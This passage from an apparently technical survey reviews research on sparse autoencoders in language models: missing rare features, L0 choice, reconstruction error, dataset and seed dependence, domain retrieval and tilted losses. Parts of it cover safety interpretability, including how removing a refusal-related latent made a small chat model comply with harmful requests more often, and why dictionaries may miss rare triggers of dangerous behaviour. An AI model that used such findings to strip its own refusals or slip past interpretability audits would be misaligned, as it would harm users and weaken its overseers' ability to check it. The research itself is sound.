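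When the poison appears in a recipe, this mixed latent is about half as active as in a court report, and the reconstruction contains almost as much of the legal-language feature as of the poison feature. The calculation does not depend on how often the poison appears, so the best latent for a very rare feature is just as badly mixed. The legal latent remains unmixed because the autoencoder now uses it only for texts without the poison.

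Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so a comparison by reconstruction error would favor the trained one. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training does not settle on it, wherever it starts. In a smaller test with five features, a dictionary that began with the correct directions became mixed after they lowered L0 from 2 to 1.8.

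In the test with 50 features, a low L0 distorted every latent, especially those for the most common features. Even the rarest feature was active on 5% of inputs, so the experiment does not show how much more or less the latent for a much rarer feature would be distorted. Latents are also distorted when two features seldom occur together, because each feature's latent picks up a negative amount of the other feature. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a little "not Harry Potter".

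Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many other latents remained correct. Starting L0 at 20 and lowering it to the correct value of 11 during training gave the right features, while starting at 2 and raising it left many of them wrong, so it is safer to start too high.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it by finding the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least, since mixed latents tend to share components. In their artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest where a few latents were best at detecting labelled concepts, and they conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. The Gemma Scope scores that Vafaii and colleagues report are consistent with this. Among the dictionaries with 524,288 latents, single-latent accuracy rose from 71.3% at an L0 of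 22 to 77.4% at 227, the highest setting they tested.

### Features with few examples or none

Correcting for frequency helps the optimiser use each example fully, but it cannot reduce the noise in the examples. Suppose that whenever a rare feature appears, the part of the activation that the rest of the dictionary cannot explain is the sum of the feature and an unrelated remainder of equal length. A direction learned from one example then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the true one. Averaging eight examples with independent remainders raises this to 0.94. If all eight come from the same document and share the same remainder, the similarity stays at 0.71, even with a faster optimiser.

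BeFOND learns no more about a feature with no examples than plain gradient descent does, because the average gradient is zero and dividing it by any positive frequency still gives zero. The theorem on equal learning speeds excludes this case, since it requires every latent and every combination of latents to have some activity in the batch.

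## What sparse autoencoders miss in real language models

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features, so researchers cannot count the ones a dictionary lacks. They can instead check whether the dictionary has latents for things the model has evidently learned, study the part of each activation that the reconstruction leaves out, or train several dictionaries and compare them.

### Concepts with and without a latent

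In the main study of coverage, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tested their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one with "especially" in place of "such as" barely passed.

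Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The dictionary therefore had no dedicated latent for many things the model could recall.

To find out what determines coverage, the researchers took between 100 and 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for the word in text similar to the training data. This overcounts some concepts, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Elements that appeared often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below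 one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was similar for all four categories.

| Width of dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | slightly below one in 1 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | slightly below one in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | nearly 12 million | slightly below one in 12 million |

The allocation model gives the same pattern for on-off features with a frequency exponent of 1.

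Templeton and colleagues concluded that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, about 83 times as many as their largest dictionary had. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must also grow 83-fold, and the computation, which is proportional to the product of the two, would grow almost 7,000-fold. For a language model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder of a billion-latent dictionary would together contain about 8 trillion weights. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models the effects of width and data jointly, adapting a rule from language-model training in which repeating the same tokens brings diminishing returns.

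The estimate is a long extrapolation, and it applies only to latents dedicated to a single concept. A dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a rare element might lack a latent because the autoencoder was trained on few examples of it or because Claude itself had learned little about it. The second explanation is less plausible for the boroughs, which Claude had learned about in detail. The four categories contain only everyday nouns, so the threshold may be different for features that control dangerous behaviour.

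Some of the additional latents in a wider dictionary represent new concepts, while others represent finer versions of concepts that a narrower dictionary already had. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearest latents of the smallest one. Researchers who later swapped groups of latents between narrow and wide dictionaries again found both kinds.

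### Wider coverage of models since 2024

The dictionaries that companies released in 2025 and 2026 cover more models and layers, but most are much narrower than Anthropic's largest. Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. Its developers recommend dictionaries of about 262,000 latents for most purposes. If Anthropic's threshold applies here, a dictionary of that size has a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 262,000 tokens, and a lower chance if some of its latents are dead.

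He and colleagues evaluated dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the smallest of their Qwen3 models. The wider dictionaries were not always better, even on the usual measures of reconstruction. For the outputs of attention modules, they preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. He and colleagues suspect that the additional latents split stable features into less consistent pieces.

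Wide dictionaries are becoming easier to train. The graphics processor's memory limits their size, and storing numbers less precisely saves memory. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire used this approach to train a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single processor. A one-in-a-billion concept might still need a dictionary about a thousand times wider.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

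It is tempting to treat the reconstruction error as a measure of how many features are missing. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, show why this can be misleading. They ran published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. Using 150,000 of these, they fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

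$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx.$$

The map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error on the remaining activations, depending on the dictionary. A similar prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variation in that length.

A missing feature can produce error that a linear map can predict. If the dictionary lacks a direction at right angles to its others, the error along that direction is the activation's component there, which a linear map can calculate. The same is true of a missing signal that is present on nearly every token, such as a slowly changing signal for position in the text. A sparse dictionary may leave such a signal out because representing it would use up an active latent on every token. Researchers therefore cannot use linear predictability alone to tell a missing rare feature from a signal that is nearly always present.

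To separate the two, Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths. The nonlinear part of the error, which the map cannot predict, stayed nearly constant as width increased, at least in the middle layers and at a fixed L0. The total error fell towards a floor well above this part. They attributed the part that falls with width to absent features, since a wider dictionary can learn more of them, and the rest of the predictable part to linear error that persists at any width. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, the share of variance that a dictionary of $m$ latents leaves unexplained was roughly

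$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

and the nonlinear part was 0.122. The table applies these fitted values to three widths.

| Width | Absent features | Persistent linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

For the dictionary with about a million latents, features missing from the dictionary account for only about a seventh of the error. With a billion latents, missing features would account for 0.4% of the variance, and that 0.4% would include every feature too rare to have a latent. The size of the error is therefore not a reliable measure of how many rare features the dictionary misses.

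The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer features that a wider dictionary could learn. The researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest. A more thorough search for the best active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If this part consists of nonlinear functions of features, adding more directions to the dictionary may never remove it.

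The split depends on fitted curves, and in some other layers the nonlinear part did decrease somewhat with width. Wide dictionaries had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones, so many of these tokens are simply hard to reconstruct. A large error alone is therefore a poor warning of something new, and a monitor could instead look for errors larger than the linear prediction.

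### What the loss of performance means

The language model uses some of the information that the reconstruction leaves out. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error both worsen the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) describes this drop in performance as a tradeoff for making activations interpretable. Its example is the earlier estimate that using the reconstruction reduces GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

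As with GPT-4, a high score can hide the cost. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained a dictionary on web text for a small Qwen chat model. It recovered 97% of the model's performance on web text but still raised the average prediction loss by 0.28. (Deleting the activation, the baseline for this score, raised the loss by almost 10.)

Some researchers reply that a dictionary can be useful for a particular task even if it damages the model's overall performance. The compute estimate is also hard to make, because it requires knowing how well smaller versions of the same model would perform. The estimate also depends on where the dictionary is inserted, since replacing the output of one attention module usually does much less harm than replacing the whole residual stream. A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is useful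 either, because the original 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation reconstruct it exactly but may explain nothing.

How much the lost performance matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. One good latent can be enough to recognise or change a behaviour, even if the dictionary lacks many other features. But an investigator would need a nearly complete dictionary to conclude from it that a model contains nothing dangerous, and the GPT-4 figure is strong evidence that the dictionary for that model falls short of this.

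### Web text and conversations

Kissane and colleagues tested how much a safety-relevant feature depends on the training text. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens and the same settings for each. One was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They put both datasets into the model's chat format.

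On standard metrics, each dictionary did somewhat better on the kind of text it was trained on. The chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance on conversations and 74% on web text, while the web dictionary explained 75% on conversations and 81% on web text.

The difference was much larger for refusal. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. To calculate it, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and repeated the subtraction on the reconstructions. The chat dictionary preserved the direction much better. It took more than 32 latents from the web dictionary to approximate the direction better than one latent from the chat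 dictionary did.

The latents in the chat and web dictionaries also had different meanings. The most important one in the chat dictionary was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. When the researchers removed its direction from the model's activations, the model complied with harmful requests slightly more often than when they removed the refusal direction. The closest latent in the web dictionary responded more broadly to mentions of harm, including words such as "bomb", and removing it was less effective.

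This is the difference between a dangerous subject and a specific dangerous situation. Text about bombs is fairly common on the web, but requests for help building one are much rarer. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of this width has too few latents for one to represent something so rare in its training text. The refusal latents that He and colleagues found after training on educational pages do not contradict this, because a latent can push a model towards refusal without precisely detecting the requests that the model refuses.

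The autoencoder's training text mattered more than whether the language model was trained as an assistant. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations for conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text. These results come from one small model, one type of autoencoder and one training run for each dataset, so other models may differ.

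The effect can also distort comparisons between types of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats coverage of the training data as a separate source of failure and warns that an apparent advantage of one design may come from better coverage. A fair test therefore needs to train both designs on the same data.

### Text that the model writes itself

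A language model can also generate the training text, which avoids choosing between outside sources. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the marker that begins a text and let them continue freely. They then trained dictionaries on this text, using about 100 million tokens for most models. They hypothesized that outside text includes material the model never learned to process properly, and that this leads to unreliable latents.

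One experiment compared pairs of dictionaries trained on the same dataset from different random starting points, counting the latents in one that had a close match in the other. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents had a match when the dictionaries were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on three collections of instructions. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, however, two of the three collections gave nearly the same share of matches as the model's own text.

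The comparison with web text went mostly against the hypothesis. A model's own text gave less agreement than the Pile for all five models, and less than FineWeb, another web collection, for four of them. For example, 9.1% of latents in Llama 3.1 8B matched with its own text and 10.7% with the Pile. Cho and colleagues think that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models have learned. Their method did better on the share of latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences, which was lower than with web text for five of seven models.

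Text that the model writes freely solves the problem of a mismatched source only if it resembles the inputs that matter, and it can still miss rare features. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens of the model's own writing, a sample of 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of including it. The model may also never write the input that would trigger a dangerous behaviour, even if it would respond to that input when someone else supplied it.

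### Differences between random seeds

Sparse autoencoders trained on identical data learn different sets of latents if different random seeds set their initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the latents depend on the seed. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one by the similarity of their encoder weights, and again by the similarity of their dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

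By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. After nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

Many latents that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run on the same data would find. The latents that activated least often were the least likely to appear in another dictionary, although some that appeared in only one activated quite often.

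With more runs, researchers can estimate how reliably each latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

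Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable latents responded mostly to superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Switching them off affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable latents. So most of the unstable latents in these dictionaries do not seem to represent rare but important concepts. But an average over ordinary text would give little weight to a latent that mattered only on a catastrophic input.

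Other dictionaries may also still contain the information in an unstable latent. The unstable latents' directions lay mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, which was much the same for every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane in different ways.

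The type of autoencoder also affects stability. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same trade-off on Pythia 160M. With about 32 active latents, ReLU was more consistent between seeds than TopK (0.82 compared with 0.78) but explained less of the variance (84% compared with 90%).

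A latent's best match in another dictionary can still have a different meaning. In the BatchTopK experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, both pairing methods gave the same partner in the full version for 67% of latents trained on 5 million tokens, but very few of these matches were close. With ReLU, a latent for medical topics in the smaller run was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

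Combining several dictionaries can recover features that one training run missed by chance, but not features that are absent from the data, because every run uses the same sample. So if 96 dictionaries all lack a latent for some danger, that is not evidence that the language model lacks a feature for it.

### Latents that almost never activate

A dictionary can have many rarely active latents without having found the rare features, as Neel Nanda's replication of an early Anthropic study shows. The replication used the MLP of a one-layer language model, and about 60% of its latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents formed a separate group, with frequencies well below those of the ordinary latents.

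The encoder weights of these latents pointed in almost the same direction, and 97.5% of the latents had weights with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. The latents therefore tended to respond to the same inputs rather than to thousands of different rare concepts, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Their dictionary directions, which determine what they add to the reconstruction, were quite different. Nanda could not find a clear meaning for the group. Removing the whole group lowered the share of the language model's performance that the dictionary recovered by only one percentage point, from 92% to 91%.

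The cause is uncertain. One suggestion is that the latents were gradually dying. If a latent contributes nothing useful, the L1 penalty keeps pushing its activity down, and its measured frequency depends mainly on when training stops. But these latents became more active late in the run. A second run with a different seed also produced a group with nearly the same encoder direction, so the direction may reflect something real in the language model. When Nanda forced the latents away from that direction, another group formed around a new one. A run on a two-layer model produced few such latents, so training does not inevitably produce many of them.

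A count of rarely active latents is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary covers rare concepts. Comparing encoder weights can reveal a group like Nanda's, but measuring the effect of removing a latent is less helpful, because removing one for a real one-in-a-million concept would barely change the average score, just like removing a useless one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the few inputs on which the latent is active.

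## Choosing training data and reweighting the loss for rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns what is common in its training text, so researchers can make it learn a rare concept by training it on text in which that concept is common. They can also change the loss so that a few badly reconstructed inputs count for more than thousands of well reconstructed ones. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried both in *Decoding Dark Matter*. With either method, the autoencoder keeps its usual encoder and decoder and still learns from a sample of activations.

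### More text on a chosen subject

Suppose a feature is active only in texts on one subject, and those texts make up a share $q$ of a collection. If the feature has frequency $p$ in the whole collection, it has frequency $p/q$ in a sample of only those texts. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, holds more than 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 10 billion tokens. A selection of 14 million tokens is about 0.14% of that, so a feature that occurs only in the selection is about 700 times as common there as in the full collection. If the threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries held here too, a dictionary trained on the selection could be about 700 times narrower and still have an even chance of containing a latent for that feature.

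Researchers can search much more text than they can practically train an autoencoder on, so they can find examples of a rare concept that an ordinary sample would have missed. They are still limited to the examples in the collection they search, so a concept that occurs eight times there occurs at most eight times in the selected data.

Researchers can also write examples of a rare concept and add them to the training data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the dictionary with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few that were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the latent that best predicted harmful requests responded to passages about modifying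 pathogens. The report gives examples but no counts, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. In later experiments with classifiers, Anthropic again included extra biology text to get more accurate biology latents.

### Retrieving text that resembles a few examples

Muhamed and colleagues start with a small set of texts on a chosen subject, retrieve similar texts from a large corpus and fine-tune a general autoencoder on them. They call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder. They also compare several ways of choosing the texts.

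Keyword retrieval scores documents by the words they share with the seed set. BM25, the version used here, gives more weight to rare words, less to each further repetition of a word, and less to matches in long documents. It can miss a text that discusses the same idea in different words.

Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to the seed texts. Two texts can therefore match without sharing any distinctive words.

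Both methods compare texts without considering what the autoencoder has already learned. Gradient-based reranking, with a method called TracIn, takes this into account. Let $z$ be a candidate text, $z'$ a seed text and $L_w$ the loss of an autoencoder with weights $w$. One small training step on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the seed text to approximately

$$L_w(z') - \eta\,\nabla L_w(z)\cdot\nabla L_w(z').$$

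A training step on the candidate text reduces the loss on the seed text more when the dot product of their gradients is larger. Muhamed and colleagues first used keyword or dense retrieval to cut OpenWebText to 1% of its size, then used TracIn to choose from what remained.

The experiments applied these methods to an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for the middle of Gemma 2B, an early open model from Google. The table gives the size of each experiment.

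| | Physics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Seed text | 9,200 tokens of research papers | 4,072 tokens of toxic text |
| Retrieved text | 13.9 million tokens | 5.25 million tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 updates | 500 updates |
| Test text from the seed's source | 4.8 million tokens | 3.4 million tokens |
| Test text from another source | 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions | none |

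The baseline was the same autoencoder fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText. On the physics papers, fine-tuning on retrieved data disturbed Gemma's predictions less than this baseline at comparable L0 with every retrieval method. Dense retrieval did better than keyword retrieval, and reranking improved the results slightly further. The order was similar for toxic text, where dense retrieval followed by reranking did best.

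The dictionary trained on text found by keyword retrieval did reasonably well on research papers but much worse on the physics questions, which had a different format. The dictionary trained repeatedly on the seed set alone had the same problem. Both had probably adapted to the wording or layout of the papers as well as to physics.

These scores are averages over physics text, so a concept that is rare within physics hardly affects them. To look for rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues examined which tokens each latent makes the model more likely to produce. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most. Dense retrieval covered far more of the tokens that were rare in the physics papers than the baseline did, and the pattern was similar for toxic text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent that makes the model more likely to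 write "boson" might not be active on every text about bosons. A direct test would need labelled examples of the rare concepts.

### Removing gender from a classifier

The best-known result for specialised autoencoders comes from Bias in Bios, a test in which a classifier must distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can label every training biography correctly by detecting gender. The test data contain equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of these four groups the classifier handles worst.

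*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT. Researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and identify the latents that affect the classifier's answers. They then switch off the latents that are irrelevant to profession, and can retrain the classifier afterwards. In the paper's experiment, people inspected 67 latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant.

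Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies as the seed set and retrieved 8 million tokens from the Pile. They fine-tuned the general autoencoders in every layer on this text with the ordinary loss. In the table, gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
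| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Switching off neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| General autoencoder | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised autoencoder | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

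The paper's summary reports a 12.5% improvement in worst-group accuracy, meaning 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. This is a relative increase of about 16%, and it cuts the worst group's error rate by about half. With a retrained classifier, the difference shrinks to 0.5 points.

The comparison may not be fair. The scores for the general autoencoder are identical to those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where people chose which latents to switch off. Muhamed and colleagues describe choosing latents automatically, using the gender labels in the balanced data. They tried switching off between 1 and 200 latents and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. If they took the general autoencoder's scores from the earlier paper, the two rows differ in how the latents were chosen as well as in the dictionary. The labels also give SHIFT information it was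 designed to work without. Later results suggest that the method of choosing latents matters. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested another selection method on the same task with three language models. That method matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of the best baseline, excluding the classifier trained on balanced data, and used fewer latents than SHIFT.

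A further experiment avoids this doubt. Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of the general autoencoder's 32,768 latents, which lowered worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Fine-tuning the reduced dictionary on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. With a retrained classifier, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 57.1% to 88.5%. So fine-tuning can restore useful features that a dictionary lacks. But the researchers reported no results for a dictionary fine-tuned on random text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from retrieval. Gender and nursing are also common subjects, so the experiment tests how well a dictionary covers a chosen subject and is only weak evidence about rare concepts.

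### Training a dictionary on one domain

Researchers can also skip the general autoencoder and train a new one on a single domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. These autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0, although Gemma Scope was trained on billions of tokens.

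They describe latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear, among others. The Gemma Scope latents they show respond to words such as "often", "get" and "a". These examples were selected, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it. Part of the gain in explained variance may come from the format of the text, since about 183,000 of the text examples are multiple-choice questions from the same collection of medical entrance exams.

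O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their main evidence is that a linear map could predict less of their dictionary's remaining error than of Gemma Scope's. But Engels and colleagues showed that this kind of error is not a reliable measure of missing features, especially rare ones. A disease that appears in one medical question in a million would probably be absent from all 195,000 examples.

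A dictionary that suits one source of medical text may suit another less well. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains autoencoders for medical search on one collection, then tests them and the explanations of their latents on five others.

### A second autoencoder for the errors

Fine-tuning a general autoencoder on one domain can make it worse at everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* by leaving the general autoencoder unchanged. They train another autoencoder to predict what the general one gets wrong on text from the new domain. If $\hat{x}$ is the general reconstruction, the new autoencoder receives the activation $x$ and learns to produce

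$$\hat{e} \approx x-\hat{x}.$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{x}+\hat{e}$. The added autoencoder has no decoder offset, so it leaves the reconstruction unchanged when none of its latents are active. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that combining the reconstructions of several autoencoders is equivalent to joining their lists of features, so the sum is still the output of a single dictionary.

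Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with three kinds of text. They used a billion tokens of each and added only 1,024 latents, about five of which were active on an average token. The table gives the share of variance explained, and its last column shows how fine-tuning the whole general autoencoder instead affected the results on general web text.

| Domain | General autoencoder | With added autoencoder | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, general web text |
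|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

The general autoencoder originally explained 71.9% of the variance on web text. Full fine-tuning gave the best result on each domain but badly reduced this general performance. Adding one new autoencoder lowered it by at most 0.2 points, and adding all three lowered it by about half a point to a point. On Russian text, adding the new autoencoder reduced the language model's prediction loss from 4.7 to 2.1.

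The method also found latents for new subjects. One chemistry latent responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three general latents with the most similar directions responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. In an automated test, explanations of the chemistry latents predicted their activity better than explanations of general latents, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.67. The researchers tested the two groups on different kinds of text, so this comparison is only approximate.

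Koriagin and colleagues found that an added autoencoder trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly trained latents interfered with the reconstruction. A rare and dangerous subject may not have that much relevant text. The added autoencoder also minimises an average loss, so it first learns the most common features that the general one missed. A concept that is rare even within chemistry can still lack a latent.

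### The need to name a subject

All these methods require someone to choose the subject in advance. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor seed set can produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts or inherits the seed's biases. Examples are easy to find for physics or medicine, but nobody can assemble a seed set for a danger that nobody has thought of. An investigator might collect text about deception, sabotage and poisons without including anything similar to the input that triggers a particular model's harmful behaviour.

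Training data on the right subject may still miss the intended features. A seed set of articles about fraud retrieves more such articles, but the model may use different features when it helps a user commit fraud. Similarly, using web text in the refusal experiment led to a latent for mentions of harm instead of one for harmful requests. A seed set of conversations would come closer to the intended features, if the corpus contained similar conversations to retrieve.

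### The tilted loss

Changing the loss requires no choice of subject. The tilted loss gives exponentially more weight to the inputs with the largest error. For $N$ inputs with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$ and a tilt $t$, it is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{t\ell_i}\right).$$

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) studied this loss in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. When $t$ is close to zero, $e^{t\ell_i}$ is approximately $1+t\ell_i$, and $R_t$ approaches the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum. If one input has the largest loss $\ell_{\max}$, then for large $t$

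$$R_t \approx \ell_{\max}-\frac{\log N}{t},$$

which approaches $\ell_{\max}$. Minimising the tilted loss therefore ranges from minimising the average loss to minimising the worst one. (A negative tilt does the opposite and approaches the smallest loss.)

The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual inputs, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}}.$$

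Suppose that nine inputs have a loss of 1 and one hard input has a loss of 5, so the mean is 1.4. At a tilt of 1, the tilted loss is

$$\log\left(\frac{9e^{1}+e^{5}}{10}\right)\approx 2.85,$$

and the hard input's weight is $e^5/(9e+e^5)$, or about 86%. The table shows other values.

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of the hard input |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1.40 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 14% |
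| 0.5 | 1.99 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.85 | 86% |
| 2 | 3.85 | 99.7% |
| 500 | 4.995 | almost 100% |

Because the weights grow exponentially, a modest tilt can make up for great rarity. If the hard input were one in a million instead of one in ten, a tilt of about 3.5 would give it half the total weight.

Unlike the natural gradient, the tilted loss also changes which dictionary is best. In the earlier colour example, leaving out blue raised the average error by only 0.1%. At a tilt of 20, the dictionary without blue has a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.01 for one that includes blue.

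The effect is smaller in practice because Muhamed and colleagues calculated the tilted loss separately for each batch. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, the ordinary loss gives each token a weight of 1/4,096. Tilting can raise this weight to at most 1, a 4,096-fold increase. Tilting also can't help when the rare token isn't in the batch. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates covers about 4 million tokens and has only a 0.4% chance of including a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. Retrieval and tilting therefore work best together. If retrieval first made the feature 700 times as common, it would appear about three times in such a run, and tilting could then give it much more weight each time.

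### What tilting did to the dictionaries

Muhamed and colleagues first used a tilt of a billion on a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Compared with the ordinary loss, tilting reduced the largest reconstruction error but slightly raised the average. Errors on rare tokens became smaller and more even. The dictionary's directions were also more spread out, with 40 principal components accounting for their variation instead of 21. But this dictionary had only 64 latents, with 16 active on an average token, so it was much less sparse than those researchers use for large models.

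They then fine-tuned the Gemma autoencoder on the retrieved physics and toxicity texts with tilts of 500 and one billion. Tilts this large put nearly all of a batch's weight on the token or tokens with the highest loss, which may be why the two tilts gave overlapping results for toxic text.

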